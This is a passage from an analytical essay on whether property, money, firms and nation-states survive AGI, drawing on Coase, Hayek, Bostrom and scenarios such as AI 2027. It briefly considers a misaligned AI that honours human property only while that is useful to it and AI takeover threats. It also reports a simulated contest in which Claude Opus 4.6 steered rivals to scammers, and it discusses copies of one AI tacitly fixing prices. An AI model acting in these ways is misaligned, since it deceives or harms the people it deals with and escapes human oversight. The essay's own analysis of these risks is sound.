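Whether ownership survives, and for whom, depends above all on what the most powerful AIs are trying to do.

*Misaligned AI.* A single misaligned AI that dominated the world would have no partners to reassure that their property was safe, so it would respect human property rights only while human cooperation was still useful to it, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Several misaligned AIs might respect each other's property rights, but they would extend those rights to humans only if excluding humans endangered the AIs' own property. That becomes less likely as AIs get better at verifying each other's intentions.

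*AI obedient to a few people.* The people who give the orders effectively own whatever they choose to take. A commenter on Lermen's post imagined a company's leaders dividing the universe into regions to settle their disagreements, then training the next AIs to obey each leader only within that leader's region. This would be a property system with a real enforcer, but it would exclude most people. The commenter thought the leaders might use existing shareholdings as a ready-made way to divide it. Another replied that plotters would more naturally take equal shares, since the biggest shareholders might not be in the plot.

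Everyone else would keep their houses and shares for as long as the leaders allowed it. Alexander argues that they might allow it because anyone seizing control would need help from politicians and business leaders who did well under the old order. Their help would matter mainly before the seizure succeeded, so the protection could be temporary.

*AI that upholds the law.* Everyone with a recorded title would keep their property, including homeowners, pension funds and foundations, and so would AIs if the law lets them own things. But governments can legally tax property and change the rules about it, so even enforcers that always followed the law would not guarantee today's fortunes. Owners would also need protection from AIs that could talk them into bad contracts. Courts can already cancel agreements made under undue influence, and a stronger version of those rules might provide that protection.

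Ownership of something as large as a galaxy would probably come with conditions. A commenter on Lermen's post pointed out that people may own animals but may not torture them, and that neighbours might similarly insist on inspecting a galaxy to make sure nobody was suffering there. Such a rule would be harder to enforce over interstellar distances.

Secure property rights would not benefit people who owned no property. But if those people could still vote for redistribution, AIs that upheld the law would help carry it out.

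## Money and prices

A bank balance, like a land title, is a record that somebody has to enforce. But unlike a house, which provides shelter even if nobody else wants it, a dollar is useful only if somebody will accept it. Money could therefore become worthless after AGI even if the courts still protected every account.

Economists define money by its functions. It is a means of payment for settling purchases and debts, a unit of account for quoting prices and keeping books, and a store of value that people can keep and spend later. The same money does not always serve all three functions. During the hyperinflation of 1923, Germans still paid for bread in marks but avoided saving in them if they could. Chileans quote house prices in the unidad de fomento, a unit that rises with inflation and exists only in accounts, but they pay in pesos.

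People accept dollars mainly because they expect others to accept them. The American government supports that expectation by demanding taxes in dollars, and the Federal Reserve supports it by limiting the supply. A company run by AIs might need dollars only to pay taxes, but it would still have to earn them by selling goods such as food or apartments to whoever had dollars. The currency could then outlast human work for as long as the state could tax the AI economy. If the state could no longer do so, AIs could pay each other in claims on computing power instead, and a pensioner's savings might buy nothing.

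### OpenAI's warning and Musk's forecasts

The claim that money won't matter after AGI can mean that nobody will use money, or that saving now to spend after AGI is a poor strategy even if the economy still runs on money. One commenter on Rudolf's essay insisted on this distinction and defended only the second claim. The usual argument for it in that discussion was that extra money would add little to anyone's comfort.

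Another reader thought this overlooked people who want to spend money on large altruistic projects. Someone with $1 million owns two billionths of the world's wealth. If they kept that share through the transition, they could direct the same fraction of a far larger total.

OpenAI's warning to investors is closer to the second claim. According to heise online's *Investments are donations*, OpenAI told investors on its website to think of their investment as a donation because of uncertainty about the role of money once AGI exists. OpenAI wrote only that this role "may be difficult to know", which is less dramatic than the headline of the NDTV article that quotes it, *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* A risk warning also protects a company from later complaints, so it is weak evidence of what the company expects. SoftBank led a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so the warning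 doesn't seem to have put investors off.

*Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that money would be irrelevant by 2036. He reasoned that people want money for goods and services, and that AI and robots will produce more of both than anyone can consume. Months earlier, he had described wages as "a database for labor allocation", which nobody would need once machines did the work. Fortune reported that he advised people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years.

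Paying wages is only one use of money. Retired people don't sell their labour, but they still use money to choose between a holiday and a new kitchen.

Musk also predicted in the *Economist* interview that deflation would become the main economic problem. Deflation means that each dollar buys more, so it can happen only while people still use dollars. If prices halved every year, $1,000 kept in a drawer for five years would buy as much as $32,000 does now. This gives some support to the advice about retirement, because small savings would buy much more, but not to the forecast that money will disappear.

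Musk also predicted that "energy will be the true currency", according to Business Chief's *Elon Musk*. He expects robots to mine materials, build solar panels and make chips without relying on the monetary system. But if people or machines traded claims on energy and quoted prices in kilowatt-hours, they would be using a new kind of money. Musk has also said that SpaceX could become worth more than the rest of the Earth, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* That comparison requires a unit of account, even if nobody uses it to make payments.

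The investor Vinod Khosla, whom Lichtenberg also quotes, would amend Musk's forecast to say that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". The condition matters because abundant goods don't make money irrelevant to people whom the owners deny access.

### What would stay scarce

Musk said at a US-Saudi investment forum that "constraints on power like electricity and mass" would remain, as Briefly's *Elon Musk says AI and robotics will make money 'irrelevant'* reported. These physical limits could arrive quickly. People now use about 19 trillion watts of power, and about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled every year, it would exceed that sunlight in about 13 years.

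Land is another limit. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that in *AI 2040* armies of robots build new apartment buildings, so everyone who wants a nice home has one. Robots can make buildings cheaper, but they can't put everyone's apartment next to the same park. Positional goods, such as a view of that park or an original painting, stay scarce however many robots there are. Computing power stays scarce as long as somebody can think of a further use for it, and people who want to simulate a galaxy or design a new species will keep finding uses for a long time.

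Musk's argument is stronger for ordinary consumption. Nobody pays for each glass from a public drinking fountain, because collecting payment would cost more than the water is worth. Many more goods could become free in the same way, and people might then need money for only a few things. They would still need some way to decide who gets those things.

### Rationing without money

A government could hand out goods directly. Trammell and Ho note that proposals for "universal basic services" are uncommon in debates about redistribution after AGI. Direct provision works well for things everyone needs in similar amounts, such as vaccines, but less well when people want different things.

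The economist R. A. Radford described in 1945 how prisoners of war received roughly equal parcels from the Red Cross and swapped what they didn't want. Soon they were quoting prices in cigarettes, which even non-smokers accepted. When people can trade equal rations, a currency tends to emerge even if nobody plans it.

Feeding America, a network that supplies food banks, introduced an artificial currency in 2005. Before then, it offered donated food to whichever food bank was next in the queue, which could mean offering potatoes to one that already had plenty. Now each food bank gets an allowance of the currency, larger where there are more poor people to feed, and bids for the loads it wants. The currency buys only food from the network. Superintelligent planners could ration beach houses or concert seats in a similar way, with a separate allowance for each and no general-purpose money. But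 if people could exchange one allowance for another, the allowances would start to work like ordinary money.

### Whether a superintelligent planner would need prices

Economists argued about something similar in the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owned all the machines and materials, nobody would trade them, so they would have no prices. A planner choosing between a railway and a power station then couldn't tell which would use up more of what people valued.

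Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could announce prices itself. Managers would treat these prices as given, and the board would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. In an essay published in 1967, Lange wrote that computers had made this trial and error unnecessary because they could solve the equations in less than a second.

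A small example shows what such a computer would find. Suppose a planner has 90 tonnes of steel and 90 units of energy. A robot takes 2 tonnes of steel and 1 unit of energy and is worth 8 points to the planner. A battery takes 1 tonne and 2 units and is worth 7. The best plan is to make 30 robots and 30 batteries, for a total of 450 points. If fractions of a robot or battery are allowed, one more tonne of steel would raise the total to 453, and one more unit of energy would raise it to 452.

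Steel is therefore worth 3 points a tonne and energy 2 points a unit. Mathematicians call these values shadow prices. A new machine that needed a tonne of steel and a unit of energy would have to be worth at least 5 points, or the planner would do better to keep making robots and batteries. The calculation produced these prices even though the planner never bought or sold anything. In such an economy, money would survive as a unit of account, at least inside the planner's software, but not as a medium of exchange or a store of value.

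Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning in 1945 because much of what a planner needs to know is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle today or which supplier is unreliable. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, although most of them don't know why it is scarce. In the zones of *AI 2027*, the AI could collect much of this local knowledge through its workers' phones and glasses. Its copies could also report to each other honestly, which Soviet factory managers had little reason to do.

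That removes much of Hayek's difficulty but not all of it. Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody has tried a new product and seen whether it works. A planner could run rival experiments itself, but its economy would also contain billions of other AIs, which might be almost as hard to predict as the planner.

The zones that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe are an easy case for planning without internal prices. The AI there mostly aims to build more robots and factories, so it knows how much each product is worth to it. It also trades with an ordinary economy, which gives it market prices to start from. Mises accepted that a state enterprise could calculate as long as it was surrounded by markets. A superintelligence could plausibly plan the zones this way, but that is only limited evidence that it could do the same for an economy that serves billions of people with different wishes.

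In that economy the planner would have to find out what people want, and people would have a reason to exaggerate. If a lakeside house went to whoever wanted it most, everyone would claim to want it desperately. Prices discourage this, because anyone who bids more for the house has less for other things. Lie detectors, which are reliable by 2037 in *AI 2040*, might prevent exaggeration. But if two people truthfully wanted the house equally badly, the planner would still need a rule about how much each person's wishes count, and equal budgets are one such rule.

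Rudolf expects money to survive unless a single AI does all the planning, because separate actors who trade will need prices even if people never see them. Similarly, in *Introducing Plan A*, AIs with different values settle their conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". This bargaining need not involve dollars or anything else a person could hold.

### Banks's moneyless Culture

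Musk has recommended the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks as a guide to a good future with AI. The Culture is a civilisation of humans and far more intelligent machines called Minds, and one of its sayings is that money is a sign of poverty. In a 1994 essay on the series, Banks argued that a planned economy can be more productive and more moral than a market.

The Culture has advantages besides abundance. Its Minds are benevolent and mostly agree with each other. People have plenty of room because they live on ships and enormous artificial habitats, and most of them have modest wants. Nobody owns the Minds, so nobody can charge for what they make, whereas in Musk's version a company owns many of the robots.

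Even Banks didn't think abundance removed every shortage. In *Look to Windward* (2000), far more people want to hear a famous composer's new symphony in person than the venue can hold. They start trading favours for seats, and one character remarks that they have practically reinvented money. The shortage is temporary and rather comic, and it does the Culture no lasting harm. A society could probably do without money if all its remaining shortages were like this, but not if they included the energy that people and machines need to keep going.

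### Savings when prices fall

If people keep using dollars, central banks will strongly influence whether dollars remain a good store of value. *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes the economist George Selgin's case for targeting nominal income. Under this policy, the central bank keeps total spending on a steady path and lets prices fall when output grows faster than spending. David Beckworth, another economist, has considered how monetary policy might work if AGI raised real growth to 6% a year. If spending then grew by 4% a year, prices would fall by about 2%.

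At the growth rates in *AI 2040*, the choice of target would matter much more. If output doubled in a year and spending rose by 4%, prices would fall by 48%, and cash would buy nearly twice as much as before. To keep inflation at 2%, the central bank would have to let spending more than double. Cash would then lose 2% of its value that year, while shareholders might become much richer.

Falling prices would help savers at the expense of borrowers. A family with a $300,000 mortgage would still owe $300,000, even if its members had lost their jobs and new houses were selling for half as much. Governments would probably have to change the terms of many debts or pay people enough to make their payments.

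### What a price index would show

It may be hard to say whether prices have risen or fallen. Suppose people buy 100 manufactured goods at $1 each and rent one desirable location for $100 a year. After AGI, they buy 100,000 goods at 1 cent each, and the location costs $1,000 a year. Total spending has risen tenfold, from $200 to $2,000.

Measured by the old basket of 100 goods and one location, which now costs $1,001, prices have risen about fivefold. Measured by the new basket, which costs $2,000 but would have cost $100,100 at the old prices, they have fallen about fiftyfold. Statisticians calculate real growth by adjusting the change in spending for the change in prices, so it also depends on the choice of basket.

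| Basket used to measure prices | Change in prices | Growth of real output |
|---|---|---|
| Old basket | Up about 5-fold | About 2-fold |
| New basket | Down about 50-fold | About 500-fold |
| Geometric mean of the two | Down about 3-fold | About 32-fold |

American GDP statistics use the geometric mean and link the results from one period to the next. This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't describe any particular person's life. Someone whose income rose fivefold, from $200 to $1,000, would be $1 short of what their old basket now costs. If they gave up the location, they could buy 100,000 manufactured goods instead.

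New products also make it hard to compare prices over time, because they have no earlier price. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that conventional price indices had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand, largely because they missed the improvement from candles to electric lamps. Superintelligence could produce many such improvements in a single year. A cure for ageing might add nothing to GDP if it were free.

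GDP figures in scenarios are therefore less informative than they look. The AI Futures Project's footnote gives a 200-fold increase in the 2030s for both world GDP and the average person's real wealth. In the example, two equally defensible measures of the same change give figures on either side of 200. The million-point Dow in *AI 2027* is even harder to interpret because it is in dollars of 2029, which could be worth far less after rapid inflation or far more after rapid deflation.

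### The dividend tied to computing power

The citizens' dividend in *AI 2040* has the same problem. In *Introducing Plan A*, it rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase. The scenario caps growth at one doubling a year, which allows only a fourfold increase over that period, so the remaining factor of 16 must come from something other than growth.

If the dividend took a growing share of the economy, that could explain part of its 16-fold increase, but not all of it. A share that grows 16-fold without exceeding 100% must start at 6.25% or less. Paying $25,000 to each of 340 million Americans costs $8.5 trillion, so American GDP would have to be at least $136 trillion in 2033, more than four times its present level. Growth before 2033 might achieve that, but by 2035 the government would be paying out everything the country produced, leaving nothing for new factories.

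Computing power can also grow faster than the economy. The plan lets production of chips and robots grow up to fourfold a year. The purchasing power of a dividend proportional to the amount of computing power could rise just as fast, provided that computing power kept its value relative to other goods as the supply grew.

The rest of the explanation is probably deflation. *Introducing Plan A* notes that all its dollar amounts are "extreme-deflation-adjusted". If the cash payment rose fourfold while the basket used for the adjustment became 16 times cheaper, the adjusted dividend would rise 64-fold. Officials could still measure fourfold growth in the whole economy if they used a different basket to enforce the cap. The choice of basket changed measured growth by a factor of 250 in the example of the goods and the location, so a 16-fold discrepancy is quite possible.

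Benzinga's figures for the same plan are easier to reconcile with the cap. They start at $45,000 in 2032 and reach $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040. That is a 222-fold increase over eight years, within the 256-fold increase that one doubling a year would allow. In the first three years the dividend still grows faster than the cap allows, 22-fold instead of eightfold, but a moderate rise in its share of the economy could explain that.

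The starting amount of $45,000 per adult looks affordable within the scenario. The United States caps its robots at 80 million in 2032, and a permit for each costs around $200,000, so selling all the permits would raise $16 trillion. Paying about 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion. The permits would also help support the dollar if companies had to pay for them in dollars, because companies would then want the dollars that citizens had received, as they do today when they owe taxes.

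A dividend of $1.6 million for everyone would buy each person an enormous quantity of manufactured goods, but not everything a millionaire can buy today. A beach house that costs $1.6 million now would cost far more if everyone had that income. Tying the dividend to computing power wouldn't prevent this, because people would still bid against each other for land.

The choice of index could also undermine a growth cap. Suppose spending shifted towards locations until manufactured goods made up only 1% of it. Doubling the output of goods would then add about 0.7% to GDP, so manufacturing could double every year while measured growth stayed low. The governments in *AI 2040* largely avoid this problem because they enforce their cap through permits for chips and robots, which inspectors can count.

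## Firms

Prices don't direct most of what happens inside a company. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) points out that a worker who moves to another department usually does so because a manager ordered it. Lenin wanted to run Russia as one big factory. Many Western economists called this impossible, although some Western factories were already extremely large. In *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled that this contradiction puzzled him as a student.

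A company coordinates work by instruction. It is also a legal person that can own a factory, sign a contract and owe money. Most companies also have shareholders, who hold a claim on the profits.

A firm coordinates work, owns property and pays shareholders, and any of these functions could survive without the others. A government ministry coordinates thousands of people and has no shareholders. A shell company can own a ship without employing anyone. After AGI, an AI could direct a million copies of itself without a company, or shareholders could keep collecting dividends from a company that bought all its work from outside AIs.

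### Where a firm stops growing

Coase argued that firms exist because using the market is costly. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, draw up a contract, inspect the work and settle disputes. Often the buyer doesn't yet know exactly what they will need. An employment contract avoids much of this, because the worker agrees once to follow instructions within certain limits and the employer fills in the details later.

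Coase then asked why one firm doesn't carry out all production. He thought that as a firm takes on more tasks, each extra one tends to cost more to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and machines. The firm therefore grows until organising one more task itself would cost as much as buying it on the market or having another firm organise it.

Suppose that organising the nth task inside costs h × n, while buying any task on the market costs m. The firm stops growing where

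h × n = m, which means n = m/h

If m is $1,000 and h is $1, the firm does 1,000 tasks itself and buys the rest. AI could cut both costs, and the effect on the firm depends on which falls further.

| Effect of AI | m | h | Tasks inside the firm | Saving compared with buying those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1 | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| m falls 100-fold, h falls 10-fold | $10 | $0.10 | 100 | $500 |
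| m falls 10-fold, h falls 100-fold | $100 | $0.01 | 10,000 | $500,000 |
| Both fall 10-fold | $100 | $0.10 | 1,000 | $50,000 |

The last column gives the firm's total saving, m²/(2h), which is the market cost minus the inside cost, summed over every task in the firm. When both costs fall tenfold, the firm stays the same size but saves only a tenth as much.

Taxes and regulations then have more influence on the firm's size. Coase observed that a sales tax falls on outside purchases but not on the same work done inside a firm. In the example, a $50 tax on each outside purchase would expand the original firm from 1,000 tasks to 1,050. After both costs had fallen tenfold, the same tax would expand it from 1,000 to 1,500.

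The example assumes that each extra task is harder to organise than the one before. If all tasks cost the same to organise, the firm would keep growing until it had taken on everything it could do more cheaply than the market. Whether AGI leads to a few enormous firms therefore depends heavily on whether management still gets harder as firms grow.

### The case for very large firms

Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* gives reasons to think firms won't keep their present form, though Patel is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees most of the company's work through reports and summaries. Patel imagines copies of an AI Pichai replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, reviewing every change to its software and answering every customer. A central version would absorb what the copies had learned.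 The copies would have no careers to put ahead of the company's interests, and would rarely misunderstand one another.

Large firms could also spread the cost of good decisions over more revenue. Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing power for its central AI. That would be 10% of annual revenue for a company that took in $1 trillion, but 1% for one that took in $10 trillion.

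Smaller companies might avoid this by buying the same advice. Coase made a similar point against the economist Frank Knight, who had argued that uncertainty puts people with good judgement in charge of others. Coase replied that such people could sell their advice instead, as many already did.

Copying would let successful companies reproduce as well. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, and people can't be copied. A company staffed by AIs could copy the team that built its best business and use the copies to start a hundred new ones.

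Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, also predict larger firms, but start from the question of who should own the equipment. The manager of a café can learn what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Owning the shop and its ovens would let her profit from this knowledge even if she fell out with the café chain, so she would have more reason to acquire it. Central ownership becomes more attractive once AI can extract the knowledge from sales data and send it to headquarters.

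In their model, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that return the manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60%. If α is zero, any gain is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that early evidence largely fits their prediction, but the studies of industrial concentration they cite don't yet cover the kind of AI they describe. They also assume that managers try harder when they own assets, whereas an AI manager might do its best no matter who owns them.

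Even Patel doesn't think one firm must take over the whole economy. A firm has to test its internal plans against something outside, and profits and losses provide that test. Copies of one AI would also tend to share blind spots, so a firm run entirely by them could make the same mistake everywhere at once. These are good reasons to expect more than one firm, but a handful of giants might be enough to provide the test.

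### The case for contracts between agents

AI could instead break firms up into contracts between separate agents. Coase noted that private enterprise is possible without firms, giving the example of a Lancashire cotton weaver who could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit. AI agents could make such arrangements on a much larger scale by comparing thousands of suppliers, negotiating in seconds and writing a new contract whenever circumstances changed. A buyer would then have less need for employees on hand to follow instructions.

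Cheap contracts would weaken one argument for a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a headquarters with n local units needs only n links, whereas the units would need n(n − 1) links to deal with each other directly. For 100 units, that is 100 links instead of 9,900. This difference would matter much less if AIs, rather than people, could maintain the links for almost nothing.

One commenter on Kulveit's essay expected AI to raise transaction costs by making scams easier. The commenter cited a simulated business contest in which rivals asked Claude Opus 4.6 for good suppliers and it gave them the contact details of scammers. An AI that trusted its own copies but not strangers would keep more work inside the firm. If AIs learned to verify each other's intentions, they would have less reason to do so.

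Secrets are another reason for firms to last. Patel expects intellectual property to become the core of a company once anyone can copy skilled workers. General Motors could run AIs as good as Tesla's engineers, but it still wouldn't have Tesla's driving data. Data is hard to sell because buyers want to see it before they pay, and may not need to pay afterward. AIs might solve this problem. A buyer could send a copy of an AI to inspect the data and report only its value, and the seller could then delete the copy.

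The outcome will probably differ between kinds of work. Standard services such as translation are easy to describe and check, so firms could buy them from outside agents. A ten-year research project that depends on secret data is better suited to a single large firm.

### Counting competitors

A market with many firms could still have little competition if they all used the same AI. Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. American guidelines class a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. If four of those firms let copies of one model set their prices, and the copies behaved like a single seller, the score would be 40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200.

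Copies of the same AI running rival firms might compete hard if each had orders to maximise a different owner's profits. But copies with similar information could also predict that their rivals would match any price cut, and keep prices high without communicating. American price-fixing law generally requires an agreement between separate parties, and in this case there might not be one.

If AIs can merge, firms become even harder to count. Two companies' AIs could pool their memories for a few hours and then separate, and a court would have to decide whether the companies had merged or only talked. The number of sellers that would independently decide to cut a price matters to customers, but a register of companies doesn't record it.

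### What shareholders would still control

Patel expects the knowledge gap between shareholders and those who run their companies to widen. The AIs running a company would know everything about it, while its shareholders would still know, in Patel's words, "roughly nothing".

Some shareholder rights would suffer more from this than others. Selling a share requires only a buyer, but electing directors is useful only if shareholders can tell good ones from bad. Shareholders could use other AIs to monitor the managers, but they would need a reason to trust the monitors more than the managers, especially if both ran on the same model. Dividends are also less secure than they seem, because directors usually decide whether to pay them. A company could reinvest all its profits for decades, making its shareholders rich on paper without paying them anything.

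Companies might keep human directors because the law requires them. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, every director must be a natural person. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first corporations without human workers appear in 2032. They are mostly gimmicks and not very successful, and their human boards more or less manage them. Over the next few years AIs take over management, but many companies still have a human board.

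Such a board's power depends on what would happen if it rejected the AI's advice. Directors who could switch to a rival's AI would still have real control over the company. If no other AI could run the company, or if every available AI gave the same advice, the directors would have little more power than the managers in *AI 2027* whose work is only a formality.

### Modelling an AI as a firm

Another commenter on Kulveit's essay proposed that if an AI makes all of a company's decisions, economists could treat the AI itself as a firm, rather than as capital or labour. The commenter argued that others in the economy can't tell whether a company's decisions come from people or from a machine the company owns or rents.

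Such a firm would know more and act faster than the people it traded with. The commenter compared it to a high-frequency trading program, which can detect a customer's order to buy shares, buy the cheapest ones on offer and sell them to that customer.

The commenter also suggested treating Anthropic and OpenAI as clients of their AIs, and the AIs as subcontractors with very unfavourable contracts. Economists have a well-developed theory of how a client can get good work from a contractor who knows more than the client does. Much of that theory relies on payments that the client can withhold, and it is unclear what payment an AI would want, or could keep when the law doesn't let it own anything. It is also unclear where one AI subcontractor would end and another begin if AIs could copy themselves and merge. The proposal therefore seems more useful for predicting how AI-run companies would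 trade than how many there would be or who would receive their profits.

### Companies that governments shape

Coase distinguished firms, which arise voluntarily because they are efficient, from planning that a state imposes on an industry. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain absorbs its rivals' computing power under government pressure, so its size doesn't show that AI makes large firms more efficient. The many companies in *AI 2040* are equally weak evidence that AI makes small firms more efficient, because government rules on disclosure and capability help the weaker companies keep up. Governments could realistically have this much influence over companies whose products are important to national security, but these cases don't show what would happen to firms in the rest of the economy.

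### Bostrom's case for keeping the company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) gives reasons for deliberately keeping the company as an institution. Under his proposal, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world can buy shares in them, and the host government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them.

Bostrom's main reason is that courts and investors already understand company and property law, which may therefore hold up better under pressure than a new institution designed for AGI. Foreign governments would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned, and influential shareholders would have a personal interest in protecting it. The proposal is also fairly close to today's arrangements, so governments could adopt it quickly.

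In one version, a single American company sells several classes of shares. All carry a right to profits, but some have one vote each and others have 10 or 1,000. If the public bought 900 million one-vote shares and the founders received one million shares with 1,000 votes each, the founders would have 0.1% of the profits and 53% of the votes. Bostrom gives the numbers of votes only as an illustration and would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. But this structure could easily leave most shareholders with a claim on profits and no control.

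Bostrom argues that private share ownership, though unequal, would include more of the world than an American government project. The Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. For a nationalised project in which every American had an equal stake, it would be about 0.96, because the other 96% of humanity would have none. The comparison is more convincing for profits than for influence, since many shareholders leave their votes to fund managers. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 leading listed companies.

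Bostrom's proposal is mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and he expects governance to need fundamental changes after that. He argues for companies to persist through the transition rather than taking their persistence for granted.

### Objections to the proposal

Investors might not believe a government's promise to leave such a company alone. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* points out that China limits foreign investment and closely controls its own companies, and that even an American promise might not be credible. In the LessWrong discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom replied that investors still lend to the American government for 30 years at rates not especially high by historical standards.

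Those rates show that investors expect the government to repay ordinary debts, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would treat a company that controls the world's most important military technology. Bostrom acknowledges that AGI companies may be more vulnerable to seizure than defence contractors, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people. One suggested safeguard would make a company's data centres stop working unless enough foreign governments keep sending them cryptographic messages.

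The proposal would also reward people who may have made the world more dangerous. The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion because he didn't want to contribute to the risk of human extinction. Dai objects to legitimising a huge windfall for founders and early investors. Bostrom replied that governments should be reluctant to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, but could raise taxes somewhat, for example by 10 percentage points on gains above $1 trillion.

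Another participant suggested making AI companies liable for the harm they cause, using a formula from the economist Robin Hanson:

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

Here D is the damages, H is the harm to the victims, and N is how many of eight warning signs, such as self-improvement and deception, contributed to it. Lawmakers would choose M and F. If H and M were both $1 billion, F was 2 and N was 4, the company would owe $32 billion. This formula could work for moderate harms because a company is a legal person that can owe money and buy insurance. Damages couldn't compensate anyone for extinction, so the formula would have to deter companies by punishing them for smaller accidents.

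Some readers also complained that the proposal doesn't deal with an AI that tries to take over the world. Bostrom agreed that it doesn't particularly address this, but thought the alternatives had the same problem. Under the proposal, both the company and the government could at least refuse to deploy a dangerous AI. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, objected that one alternative, an international halt, would prevent anyone from building such an AI.

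Finally, a temporary arrangement might become permanent. A commenter in the same discussion argued that a corporation with AGI could become the most powerful organisation in history and block any attempt to replace it. The Dutch East India Company is a precedent on a smaller scale. Its 1602 charter required it to settle its accounts after ten years and let shareholders withdraw their money. In 1612 the directors persuaded the Dutch government to waive this requirement, and the company survived until the end of the eighteenth century. A company that controlled a superintelligence might not need a government's permission.

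## Nation-states, borders and elections

A government can tax a company or break it up because it controls more force than the company does. In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Many governments today also answer to voters.

A country can have some features of a nation-state without the others. North Korea has closed borders and a monopoly on force, but no competitive elections. Spain and Portugal don't routinely check passports at their shared border, though each has its own police and parliament. A scenario that still includes "the United States" might keep its territory and elections while AIs take over the use of force.

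Nation-states, borders and elections currently depend on people. A government controls force only while soldiers and police obey it. Borders last partly because a conquered population can resist or refuse to work. Elections last as long as the losers would rather wait for the next one than fight, and the army wouldn't help them fight.

Governments can still put heavy pressure on AI companies. In early 2026, the American defence department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. Both sides relied on contracts, courts and human officials, so the dispute is evidence about the start of the transition period, but only weak evidence about a world in which AIs do the policing and fighting.

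### What governments need from their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people may influence states more through the state's dependence on them than through voting. States need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so even autocrats have a reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. The importance of this dependence is easy to miss because no state has ever been able to do without people.

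Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education because they needed a skilled workforce, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Governments also rely mostly on people paying taxes without being forced.

Security forces limit a ruler in two ways. A ruler can't do too much harm to the groups soldiers come from, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of AIs would refuse such an order only if somebody had trained it to or it had goals of its own.

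*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (who also argued that capital will matter more than ever), applies similar reasoning to public spending. Governments build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If nearly all revenue came from AI companies, a new school would bring in almost no extra tax. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

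In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho follows earlier research in arguing that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because unrest threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Strikes cannot stop a factory that has no workers. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants to grow food, but a rich family with enough robots might need nobody.

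Such a family could also be hard to tax. In Carvalho's example, a family owns a car factory and spends its profits on food, clothes and servants. The state taxes the company's profits, the wages, and the family's income and purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its household, no sales or wages are left to tax. A government could still tax the land or charge for each robot, as governments do in *AI 2040*, if it could count the robots and make the family pay.

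AI also makes revolt harder. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce it. He presents the collapse of democracy as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. Kulveit and colleagues think the danger is substantial even if AI improves gradually and no AI tries to seize power, because states that keep slower humans in charge of defence or administration could fall behind states that don't.

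### The comparison with oil states

Much of the evidence for these arguments comes from rentier states, whose income comes mainly from payments for a natural resource. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

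Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how much each ruler feared losing power, because a ruler who fears revolt has a reason to pay for clinics. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people after AGI, since a government with good enough surveillance would have little to fear. Oman's example is therefore only limited reassurance, although it shows that a state can treat people well without needing their taxes.

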